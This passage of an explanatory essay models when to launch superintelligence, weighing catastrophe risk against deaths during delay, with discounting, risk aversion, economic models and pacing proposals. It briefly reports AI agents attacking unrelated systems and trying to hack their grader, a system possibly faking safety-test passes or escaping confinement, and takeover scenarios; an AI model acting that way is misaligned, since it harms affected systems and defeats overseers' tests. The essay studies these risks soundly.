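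The model also treats the launch as a single date, but deployment could be gradual, and early systems could change the death rate before the full launch. If they halved it, the best wait in the standard example with the constant hazard would grow from 9.4 years to about 15. If they doubled it, for example by helping people make biological weapons, the best wait would shrink to about four years. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in the death rate around that time would more likely be an increase, because new medicines need years of trials.

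Using a single date also means assuming that AI poses no further danger after a good launch. If later systems or conflicts added even a 0.1% chance of death each year, life expectancy after success would fall from 1,400 years to about 580, but the break-even risk would still be high, at 93%.

### Not knowing the risk

The model treats the starting risk as known. People who are unsure of it can use their average estimate when fixing a launch date in advance, because life expectancy falls in a straight line as the starting risk rises. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 90% should therefore choose the same date as someone who is sure it is 50%. People who can learn more about the risk before launch can do better by adjusting the date to what they find.

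The harder problem is that experts' estimates vary widely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) puts typical median forecasts of human extinction at about 5%. It also cites data from more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% of whom see at least a 10% chance of a very large-scale disaster. The paper uses a figure of 15%, but this includes permanent loss of human control as well as extinction, so it is not quite the same as Bostrom's catastrophe risk.

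If safety progress is 10% a year, then in the model, launching now maximises life expectancy whether the starting risk is 5% or 15%. If progress is 50% a year, the best wait is about seven months for a 5% risk and about two years for a 15% risk. For a starting risk of 99%, which is nearly as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares are, the best wait is about 16 years at the slower rate and five at the faster one.

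The rate of safety progress is at least as important and even harder to estimate. Researchers can count the problems they have solved, but they can't observe how much a year's work has lowered the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. At a starting risk of 50%, launching today maximises life expectancy if the risk falls by 1% a year, but waiting almost a decade does if it falls by 10% a year.

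### Unequal access to longer lives

Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years is an average, and the basic model assumes that everyone gets the treatments. One LessWrong reader suggested that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires might get them. Average life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, and the break-even risk would be about 1 in 80,000.

The average recovers quickly as access broadens. If one person in ten received the full benefit and everyone else still had 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk would be 77%. But the other nine in ten would face that risk for no benefit, so their own break-even risk would be zero. A high break-even risk for the population is therefore weak evidence that a launch is good for most of its members.

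### Outcomes worse than death

The model has only two outcomes, long life for everyone or death for everyone. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that Bostrom had neglected a third, in which AI makes life worse than death for large numbers of people. The commenter mainly feared that a powerful few would align AI with their own wishes and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

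Other readers disagreed about how likely this is. One argued that servitude would lose its economic purpose once machines did all work better than people, and that even a selfish ruler might let everyone live in comfort. Another replied that some of those who held such power would be cruel and nobody could stop them.

A small change to the model can include this outcome. Let *w* be the chance that a launch leads to lives worse than death, lasting as long as the good lives would have lasted. Let *k* measure how bad they are, so that at *k* = 1 a year of such a life is as bad as a year of good life is good. The break-even risk of death is then:

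1 − 40/1,400 − *w*(1 + *k*)

The 1 in the bracket stands for the good future that people lose, and *k* stands for the suffering they get in its place.

| Chance of an outcome worse than death | Break-even risk of death if it is as bad as success is good | If it is ten times as bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 97% | 97% |
| 1% | 95% | 86% |
| 5% | 87% | 42% |
| 10% | 77% | Never worth launching |

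At *k* = 100, a 1% chance is enough to make never launching the better choice, even if the launch could not kill anyone. The result therefore depends heavily on how bad such lives could be, and people differ greatly on that.

These outcomes also lengthen the best wait if safety work makes them less likely. With a 50% risk of death and progress of 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. An added 5% chance of lives worse than death raises it to about 11 years if those lives are as bad as success is good, and to about 16 if they are ten times as bad. But technical safety research might do nothing to prevent the servitude the commenter feared, because in that case the AI does exactly what its owners want. Waiting would reduce that danger only if people used the time to limit the owners' power.

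### A takeover that leaves survivors

Other considerations favour accepting more risk, such as the possibility that an AI that seized power might not kill everyone. Bostrom suggests that, under his assumptions, the highest tolerable chance of launching a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions) could plausibly be 100%.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if misaligned AI seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of complete extinction. People might die because killing them made the takeover easier, or because the AI's industrial expansion destroyed the environment they need. But keeping humans alive would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources eventually available to the AI, so an AI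 that cared about people even slightly might spare them. These estimates are very speculative, as the notes say. One reader thought the chance of an AI caring even a little was no more than 10 to 15%.

Surviving a takeover would hardly change the calculation if people then lived only their ordinary lifespans. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 50% and half of all people would survive it, but with only the 40 more years they would ordinarily have. They would still lose nearly all of the 1,400 years they might have had, so when choosing the timing, the takeover would count as a 49% risk of death instead of 50%.

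If the survivors also received the new medicine and lived good lives, the same takeover would count as only a 25% risk. With progress of 10% a year, the best wait would fall from 9.4 years to 2.8, and people would launch with a 37% chance of losing control to AI. The argument for tolerating more risk therefore depends on an AI taking power against people's wishes and then giving the survivors long, good lives. Redwood Research warns that some survivors could face outcomes as bad as death or worse, which would push the best launch date later again.

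## How discounting and risk aversion change the answer

The calculations so far count a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year, and they treat 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. Few people value their own lives that way. Someone who cares less about distant years, or who dislikes risking the years they already have, should choose a different launch date. Risk aversion generally lengthens the best wait, but discounting can lengthen or shorten it.

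### Pure time preference

Pure time preference means valuing a year of life less only because it is further in the future. It excludes the chance of dying before then, which the mortality hazard already covers. At a rate of 3% a year, a 60-year-old who was certain to reach 90 in perfect health would value that year about 41% as much as a year now.

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to give later well-being less weight just because it comes later. Frank Ramsey, writing in 1928 about how much a nation should save, called the practice "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that an injury matters no less because it happens much later, just as it matters no less because it happens far away. At a discount rate of 5%, one death next year would outweigh a billion deaths in 500 years. Parfit accepted that later benefits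 are often less certain or go to richer people, but thought analysts should account for those facts directly instead of discounting by date.

The objection to discounting is strongest when one group discounts the interests of another, and weaker when people discount their own old age, which wrongs nobody else. Parfit allowed that people may rationally care less about their distant future selves, because few of their present memories, plans and traits will survive. This matters a great deal for a life of 1,400 years, because for most of it the person would have little psychological connection to the one choosing now.

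A government that discounts future years of life does so on everyone's behalf, and this reduces the weight of young people's interests the most. The average 20-year-old has 57 years left and the average 80-year-old has 8.5, so the younger person would lose nearly seven times as many ordinary years in a catastrophe. At a 3% discount rate, the younger person's loss is less than four times as large.

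Nobody knows which discount rate to use. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, while large economic models typically use about 5%. *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (Houlden, 2024) gives official rates of 2% in the United States and 3.5% in the United Kingdom. Official rates usually also account for people becoming richer, so the part that reflects pure time preference is smaller.

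### Why discounting can delay or hasten a launch

At a discount rate of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is equivalent to about 33 years, and 40 years is equivalent to 18. If the only choice is to launch now or never, the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%.

The effect on timing is less obvious. Let *V* be the discounted value of life after a successful launch. At a catastrophe risk of *p*, waiting another year still gains *rp* × *V* from safety work, plus a year of life at today's quality, *q*₀. The loss is now (*m*₀ + *ρ*)(1 − *p*) × *V*, because some people die before the launch and because discounting at a rate *ρ* makes the good outcome less valuable when it comes a year later.

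If *q*₁ is the quality of life after a launch, *V* equals *q*₁/(*m*₁ + *ρ*). Setting the gains equal to the losses gives the threshold in Bostrom's appendix on quality of life:

launch-now threshold = [*m*₀ + *ρ* − (*q*₀/*q*₁)(*m*₁ + *ρ*)]/(*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*)

When life is equally good before and after a launch, *ρ* cancels out of the numerator and remains only in the denominator, so a higher discount rate lowers the threshold and lengthens the wait. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lowers the threshold from 18.6% to 15.1% and lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. The wait grows because a launch in this case offers only extra years in the distant future, which discounting makes less valuable, while a catastrophe would take away the next few decades, which still count heavily.

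If life after a launch would be vastly better, the term with *q*₀/*q*₁ almost disappears. The threshold becomes (*m*₀ + *ρ*)/(*m*₀ + *ρ* + *r*), so impatience has the same effect as a higher death rate. The same 3% rate now raises the threshold from 19.2% to 34.3% and cuts the best wait from 9.1 years to 3.6. An impatient person will accept more risk to start the better life sooner.

The table gives the best wait, in years, for the same starting risk and rate of safety progress.

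| Discount rate | Life after launch as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good | Vastly better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1.5% | 10.4 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 3% | 11.3 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

A modest improvement in life after a launch is enough to reverse the effect. At a 3% discount rate, the two effects cancel out if life after the launch is about 23% better than life now. Further improvements matter less and less. Bostrom points out that even an unlimited improvement could not justify launching immediately at every level of risk, because a dead person cannot enjoy it.

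At the 33% discount rate from the experiments, the best wait would be about 21 years if life after a launch were no better than now, and zero if it were vastly better. Very impatient people who agree on the risk could therefore still disagree by about 20 years on when to launch, because they expect different things of life afterward.

Much of the reason to move quickly in the right-hand columns comes from discounting rather than mortality. In the "vastly better" case at 3%, the loss from waiting combines a 2.5% mortality hazard with a 3% discount rate, so discounting accounts for more than half of it. Only about 0.8% of people now alive will die in the next year, and if that figure replaces the 2.5% hazard, discounting accounts for almost four-fifths.

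Bostrom observes that a fairly early launch could be best even if people stopped dying. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after a launch, the formula gives a wait of about 14 years in a world without death. Without discounting, people in that world would have no reason to launch until the risk had fallen to almost nothing. Anyone who uses the discounted model to argue for speed therefore relies partly on the claim that people should get a better life sooner, which is open to Ramsey's objection.

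### Risk aversion over years of life

Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. Accepting gives the same life expectancy as refusing, but the years they could lose matter more to them than the years they could gain.

Bostrom represents this with a curve on which the value of *x* years is proportional to *x*^(1−*γ*), where *γ* measures risk aversion. When *γ* is zero, every year adds the same value, and a higher *γ* makes the curve flatten sooner. Health economists' estimates of how people value different lengths of life imply a *γ* of about 0.15 to 0.35, and Bostrom mainly uses 0.26. Someone with that level of risk aversion would gamble their life to double its length only if the chance of success were at least 60%. They would value 1,400 years about 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times.

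The table shows how this changes the break-even risk, using the same lifespans as before.

| How people value years | Life after launch as good as now | Twice as good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 99% |
| Risk aversion of 0.26 | 93% | 96% |
| 3% discounting | 44% | 72% |
| 3% discounting and risk aversion of 0.26 | 35% | 61% |

Discounting lowers the break-even risk far more than this degree of risk aversion does. Risk aversion also modestly delays the best time to launch. With a 50% starting risk, safety progress of 10% a year, 3% discounting and life twice as good after a launch, this degree of risk aversion lengthens the best wait from 6.7 years to 8.4, which lowers the risk at launch from 25% to 21%. Even at a *γ* of 0.35, the best wait is only about nine years.

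However, the health studies concern lives of ordinary length, and the model extends their results to lives of many centuries. A person might be only mildly risk-averse when choosing between 20 and 30 years but see little value in living beyond a few hundred years. Bostrom also tried a curve on which people become proportionally more cautious as the prize grows. It gave broadly similar launch dates in most cases, but could imply much more caution when discounting was low and the improvement in quality was large.

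### Jones's model of growth and extinction

AI might bring faster economic growth as well as longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth, and then added longer lives to the benefits. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.

The model adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each moment and discounts it at a rate *ρ*:

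*U* = ∫ e^(−*ρt*) × *N*(*t*) × *u*(*c*(*t*)) d*t*, from now to infinity

Here *N* is the population, which grows at the birth rate *b* minus the death rate *m*, and *c* is consumption per person, which grows at a rate *g*. The function *u* converts consumption into well-being, with death set at zero. For a risk aversion *γ* other than 1, it is:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*)

If society adopts the AI, everyone dies immediately with probability *δ*. Otherwise people get the benefits. Adoption is worthwhile as long as *δ* is below the cutoff:

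*δ** = 1 − *U*(without AI)/*U*(with AI)

This is a break-even risk, because the alternative is never to adopt the AI.

Jones bases the constant *ū* on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives an average lifespan of 100 years. He also assumes that the discount rate minus the birth rate is 1%.

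With risk aversion of 2, and today's consumption set to 1, the formula becomes *u* = 7 − 1/*c*. Well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would make each year only a sixth better. Ordinary growth would eventually bring most of that gain. An AI that raised growth to 10% would therefore justify a risk of only 4.9%.

That ceiling does not apply to extra years of life, because each one adds 6 or 7 units, as much as the year before it, apart from discounting. If AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan to 200 years, the cutoff rises to 29.0%. Almost all of this comes from the longer lives, since halving the death rate without any extra growth would give a cutoff of about 26%.

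The table gives Jones's cutoffs, including an extreme case in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once.

| Risk aversion over consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

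In the nearly logarithmic case, well-being keeps rising as people get richer, so fast growth alone can justify a one-in-three risk of extinction. If risk aversion is 1 or less, infinite wealth is worth any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this result unappealing and notes that values above 1 are common in economics.

At those higher values, most people would gain more from longer lives than from greater wealth. But in this model, as in Bostrom's, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would consider the first worse, which would lower the cutoffs.

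### Why a more patient society might accept more risk

In Jones's model, if AI makes people infinitely rich but does not lengthen their lives, a society that cares more about the future should accept less extinction risk because it has more to lose. When the discount rate minus the birth rate falls from 1% to −0.45%, the highest acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, assuming a risk aversion of 2.

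If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30.4% to 91.2%. With risk aversion of 3, it rises from 26.9% to 91.0%.

This happens because the model holds the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die, the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. After 500 years it is about 12 times as large as it would otherwise be. A society that hardly discounts the future gives those extra people almost full weight.

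The mathematical result depends on *ρ* − *b* + *m*, the rate at which the total value of the future shrinks. This rate is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future with AI is worth about 11 times as much.

The cutoff therefore depends heavily on the birth rate. If people who lived longer had few enough children that the population grew no faster than before, the cutoff would fall back to 3.1%. Longer lives count in this formula only because they increase the number of people alive at each moment. The formula assigns no more value to 1,000 people who live for 200 years each than to 2,000 people who live for 100 years each, one group after the other.

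Much of the 91% cutoff comes from permanently faster population growth, though Jones argues that the result does not depend on it. In his second example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans, so the population doubles once and then stops growing. With no discounting, the cutoff in this example is 50%, which is still very high but far below 91%.

Counting only people who are already alive gives a similar figure. With no births, no discounting and a risk aversion of 2, the cutoff is about 52% if AI halves the death rate and makes everyone infinitely rich. Someone who gives full weight to future people can therefore accept more risk than someone who ignores them, provided AI would lead to many more future people.

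Even a cutoff of 91% does not justify launching quickly, because a society this patient loses little by waiting. In the 91.2% case, a ten-year delay would reduce the value of the future by only about 5%, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 50% to 47%. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while safety work can still reduce the risk.

### Why the two measures of risk aversion differ

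Bostrom's risk aversion of 0.26 describes how quickly extra years of life lose value, while Jones's 2 or 3 describes how quickly extra consumption loses value within a year. The difference therefore doesn't mean that Jones is roughly ten times as cautious. The same person could see little point in a second house but want a second century of life as much as the first.

The risk-aversion numbers in the two formulas are not interchangeable. In Bostrom's formula, a risk aversion of 1 or more makes immediate death infinitely bad, so no chance of it would be acceptable, even to gain a thousand years of life. Bostrom's value of 0.26, used in Jones's formula, would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth.

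The society in Jones's model is not risk-averse about length of life. With Bostrom's death rates, risk aversion of 2, 10% growth after the launch, and no births or discounting, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of 97%, the same as in Bostrom's simplest model. The cutoffs of 25 to 30% come mainly from assuming that AI would only double the average lifespan and from discounting the extra years.

### Pauses and ordinary growth

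Jones also considers an AI that people can switch off. While it runs, consumption grows by 10% a year and humanity faces a 1% yearly risk of extinction. With logarithmic well-being, the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich but carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. With risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have faced a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never switch it on in either case.

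In this version, the economy stops growing whenever the AI is off. Houlden changed that to ordinary growth of 2% a year, which reduces the loss from going without AI. In the nearly logarithmic case, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15.

Houlden then tested a six-month pause before turning on an AI that would raise growth to 30% a year. The pause lowered the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases it did slightly more harm than good, because people had to wait for the growth. It helped only when the value of extra wealth fell slowly as people got richer, and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. In the best case, the pause raised the value of the future by 3.27%; when it did harm, the loss was around 0.4%.

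Houlden's original results also suggested that longer pauses were seldom worthwhile, but Houlden added a correction in August 2025. The original code had stopped at plans that were better than similar ones but not the best overall. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed.

With Houlden's growth rates, the best pause is about 15 years if risk aversion is 2, the discount rate is 2% and the yearly risk falls by about 10% for every year of pausing. AI doesn't extend anyone's life in this version, so people lose only income by waiting, and extra income matters less to them as they get richer.

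### A tolerance of less than 1%

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious result. In their main case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and risk aversion is 1.5. Society should then accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28%. AI that was certain to lead to extinction later would be worthwhile only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

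The 0.28% figure depends heavily on how good life already is in the model. Growiec and Prettner set well-being at zero when consumption is at a minimum subsistence level. Their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, which puts well-being at 99.5% of its maximum, so growth can add almost nothing to it. This calibration also implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's calibration.

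Using Jones's figure of six, with everything else unchanged, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Jones's figure is the better guide because it comes from what people actually pay for safety. The 0.28% result is so low mainly because of the choice of scale, since the same risk aversion can produce a far higher number.

The paper's other main conclusion, that society should spend much more on AI safety, is more robust. With logarithmic well-being, Growiec and Prettner calculate that people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because with 30% growth their consumption would return to today's level in seven years. Using Jones's value of life lowers the 87.5% only to about 80%.

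Neither result settles the mortality argument, because the main model does not count longer lives as a benefit. Growiec and Prettner accept that AI might lower other extinction risks, such as pandemics, but they think it could also raise them, and that AI itself is by far the larger danger. This is a reasonable comparison of extinction risks, but it leaves out the roughly 62 million people who die each year from causes that do not threaten the species. Jones's results show how much that omission can matter.

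### How extinction risk affects impatience

Discount rates may change as people learn about the danger. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner compare two reasons for caring less about the future: the chance that a person dies and the chance that humanity dies out. Their simple model holds both chances constant from year to year and leaves out pure time preference.

For someone who cares only about their own life, dying individually and dying in an extinction are equivalent. If their yearly risk of death is 1% and the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1%, they discount the future at about 1.1%. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, in a family of stable size, discounts at only 0.1%. Their own death matters less because their children would still be alive to enjoy the future, whereas extinction would kill their children too.

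This weakens the mortality argument for people who care strongly about their descendants. A parent who dies before a launch loses centuries of possible life, but in this model the family's total well-being is unchanged as long as a child takes the parent's place. Many people would reject this way of counting well-being, since a child's survival doesn't compensate a parent for dying. Still, the model helps explain why two people with the same life expectancy might disagree about how urgent a launch is.

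If the yearly risk of extinction rose from 0.1% to 1.1%, the selfish person's discount rate would roughly double, while the family-minded person's would rise elevenfold. Both would then have less reason to invest in anything that pays off slowly, including slow safety research. Growiec and Prettner call this a paradox, because people who see more danger may do less to prevent it.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, which covers many of the policies at issue. If people believe that a pause or a safety programme will lower the risk of extinction, they also expect a longer future, and their discount rate falls again. The paradox therefore applies mainly to measures that people doubt or that would take decades to work. Growiec and Prettner derive it from theory and do not test whether people who fear extinction become less patient.

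## What a delay buys, and when it buys most

The calculations so far assume that safety work cuts catastrophe risk by the same fraction every year. That is unlikely, because researchers can learn much more from an advanced system than from its weaker predecessors, and they will probably solve the easiest problems first. A year's delay could therefore reduce the risk a lot at one stage and very little at another.

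### A burst of progress once the system exists

Bostrom divides the wait into the time before developers have a system they could deploy and any deliberate pause after that. Before the system exists, safety researchers can develop theory and study weaker systems, but they don't know which algorithms the final system will use. He expects moderate progress during this time. Once the system exists, researchers can run it in confinement, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their work.

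He expects this to bring very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year. After that, progress would return to roughly its earlier rate for several years, then become very slow. The table gives illustrative numbers for a system with a 50% catastrophe risk when it first becomes available. The numbers are based on a 3% discount rate and the assumption that life after a launch is twice as good as it is now.

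| Time since the system became available | Yearly cut in risk | Launch-now threshold | Risk at the end of the period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First three months | 90% | 1.7% | 28% |
| Following year | 50% | 5.3% | 14% |
| Next five years | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| After that | 1% | 61% | Falls very slowly |

For the first 15 months, the risk is far above the threshold, so waiting is worthwhile. Progress then slows and the threshold jumps to 25%. The risk is 14% by then, so launching is best. Without the initial burst, with steady progress of 10% a year, the best launch under the same assumptions came later, after 6.7 years, and carried a higher risk of 25%.

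The best pause in this example is also 15 months if the starting risk is 20% or 80%, but only three months if it is 5%. In Bostrom's own scenarios, which add mild risk aversion, the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

### Why build fast and then pause

Suppose developers could either have the system now or take five years to build it, with safety work cutting the risk by 10% a year in the meantime. With the slow build and a 15-month pause, they would launch in 6.3 years at a risk of 8%. With the fast build and the same pause, they would launch in 15 months at a risk of 14%. The fast build scores about 12% better in the model, because the slow build adds five years in which people die and the survivors wait for a better life. This is the reasoning behind "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing before launch.

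Bostrom also thinks the length of a pause may be easier to control than the pace of development. Technical difficulty and competition largely determine when the system arrives, but company leaders or policymakers may be able to choose how long to wait before deploying it.

The case for a fast build depends heavily on assumptions about death and discounting. The best pause stays at 15 months if we either replace the constant 2.5% mortality hazard with actual death rates or drop the discount rate, but it lengthens to 6.3 years if we do both. With that longer pause, the fast build would reach the same 8% risk on the same date as the slow build with its 15-month pause, but someone would have to keep a finished superintelligence confined for five more years.

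A long period of testing before launch could add risk as well as remove it, because the system might escape during testing. The model leaves this out by treating the system as harmless until launch. Amodei describes an incident in 2026, involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, as AI becomes more capable, such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

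### A rule instead of a date

Safety work can make a system less dangerous, and it can also reveal how dangerous the system is. Bostrom adds the second effect by assuming that nobody knows the risk when the system first becomes available. The risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing each test equals its current risk.

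By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. Two passes would put the estimate at 13%, and two failures would put it at 56%. If safety work cuts the risk by 90% a year, a test comes about every five weeks. At 10% a year, a test comes about every two years, so waiting yields much less information once safety progress slows.

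The best plan is therefore to launch when the evidence is good enough and to keep working until then. In most of Bostrom's cases this leads to a short delay, typically a year or two at most unless the system started out very risky. Testing sometimes allows an earlier launch than the best fixed date would, and sometimes a safer one. The gain is small in percentage terms, partly because the tests are infrequent and crude. They can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

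The rule works only if decision-makers respect a failed test and a dangerous system can't fake a pass. If a dangerous system could always pass, the results would be uninformative, and anyone who trusted them would launch too early. The agents that tried to hack their grader make this a practical concern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary measurement of the capabilities most relevant to AI research is also getting harder.

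### If death rates change during the pause

Effective anti-ageing medicine would greatly reduce the number of deaths during a delay. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. A 50-year wait would then involve about as many deaths as a 9.5-year wait does now, because people would die at the present rate for five years and at a tenth of it for the other 45. People could reasonably choose the longer wait as soon as they expected the treatment.

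Waiting would be riskier in a more dangerous world. Besides biological weapons, Bostrom lists swarms of autonomous drones and a major war as possible effects of AI that falls just short of superintelligence. These dangers are a reason to keep a pause short once such systems exist, but also a reason not to rush to build them, since the dangers would then arrive sooner.

The table shows how a change in the death rate at the start of the pause affects its best length, with the same rates of safety progress as before.

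| Starting risk | No change in death rate | Death rate doubles | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year | Same fall, with 1.5% discounting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 15 months | 8 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| 50% | 15 months | 15 months | 3.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 15 months | 15 months | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |

Even an enormous fall in mortality doesn't lead to a wait of many decades here, because most of the safety gains come early and people who discount the future still want the better life soon. Bostrom finds the same pattern, though his model can favour a long wait when discounting is low and the starting risk is very high.

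### The dispute over what a year achieves

Matthew Barnett thinks technologies become safe mainly through use, as people find faults and fix them. He doubts that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce existential risk by more than a tiny amount. One of his critics in a 2025 online discussion thought a well-timed pause of about five years could at least halve the risk, because it would allow far more safety work before the most dangerous systems arrived.

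About 4% of people now alive would die during a five-year pause. If a successful launch would have saved them all, a pause that halved the risk would save more people now alive than it lost, as long as the risk started above roughly 8%. A pause that lowered a 50% risk by only one percentage point would lose more lives than it saved. Barnett and his critic could therefore disagree about the pause even if they agreed completely on the value of a life.

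Another participant argued that a pause would be worthwhile even if it only postponed a catastrophe by five years, since everyone would get five more years of life. Barnett agreed that this would be true of an asteroid but disagreed about AI, because AI could also save lives.

Learning through use works best when failures are small enough to survive and correct. People can learn that way from today's AI agents, but not from a launch that kills everyone. Barnett's view is therefore a more persuasive argument for deploying weaker systems than for launching superintelligence early.

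Amodei thinks delay is more valuable now than it was in 2023. He says a pause would have made little sense then, because models could barely act in the world or deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn enough from today's models that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, safety research can advance rapidly before superintelligence exists, which strengthens the case for slowing development itself.

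Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks a delay of a year or two is far too short. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI helps with the research. Faster work by AI would speed up safety progress only if people could tell whether the results were right.

### Whether safety work is keeping up

The clearest evidence from 2026 concerns capability. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

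This doesn't mean that AI became seven times as capable. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. The philosopher Toby Ord, Mowshowitz adds, suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this. The measure also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149.

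AP (2026) reported that a separate assessment by the independent evaluator METR also found an acceleration, with Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that both organizations remain very uncertain how to interpret much of it.

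None of these figures measures whether catastrophe risk is falling, or how quickly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. The oversight measure comes closest to measuring safety, but better oversight of today's agents may not carry over to superintelligence. The evidence does support the worry that when capabilities improve faster, researchers have fewer months to study each generation of AI systems before the next one arrives.

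### Proposals for pacing

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers use pretraining loss to set shared limits. They would agree not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Like the plan with safety tests, this makes the next step depend on evidence instead of a date.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures and says developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Lorica reports that Anthropic's concerns include laboratories relying more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and using the waiting time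 to find better training methods.

A laboratory might also game the limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that developers could surely build a very capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still think the limit would do some good, especially alongside other measures.

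Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which developers could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. This applies the idea of a pause after construction to each new generation of models. The table gives estimates from Lifland and from Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, of how much time several measures would gain. All the estimates are very uncertain.

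| Measure | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- |
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| A 14-day waiting period for every new model | About 2 weeks before AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks before nearly all white-collar work is |
| A 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| Limiting capability research to 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 | About a year before an explosive rise in AI capabilities |

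Only the limit on computing power would produce a delay of even one year, the low end of the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up stronger rules. They would also move some of the computing power to safety research, so their plan could speed up safety progress as well as slow capabilities.

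### How a pause could backfire

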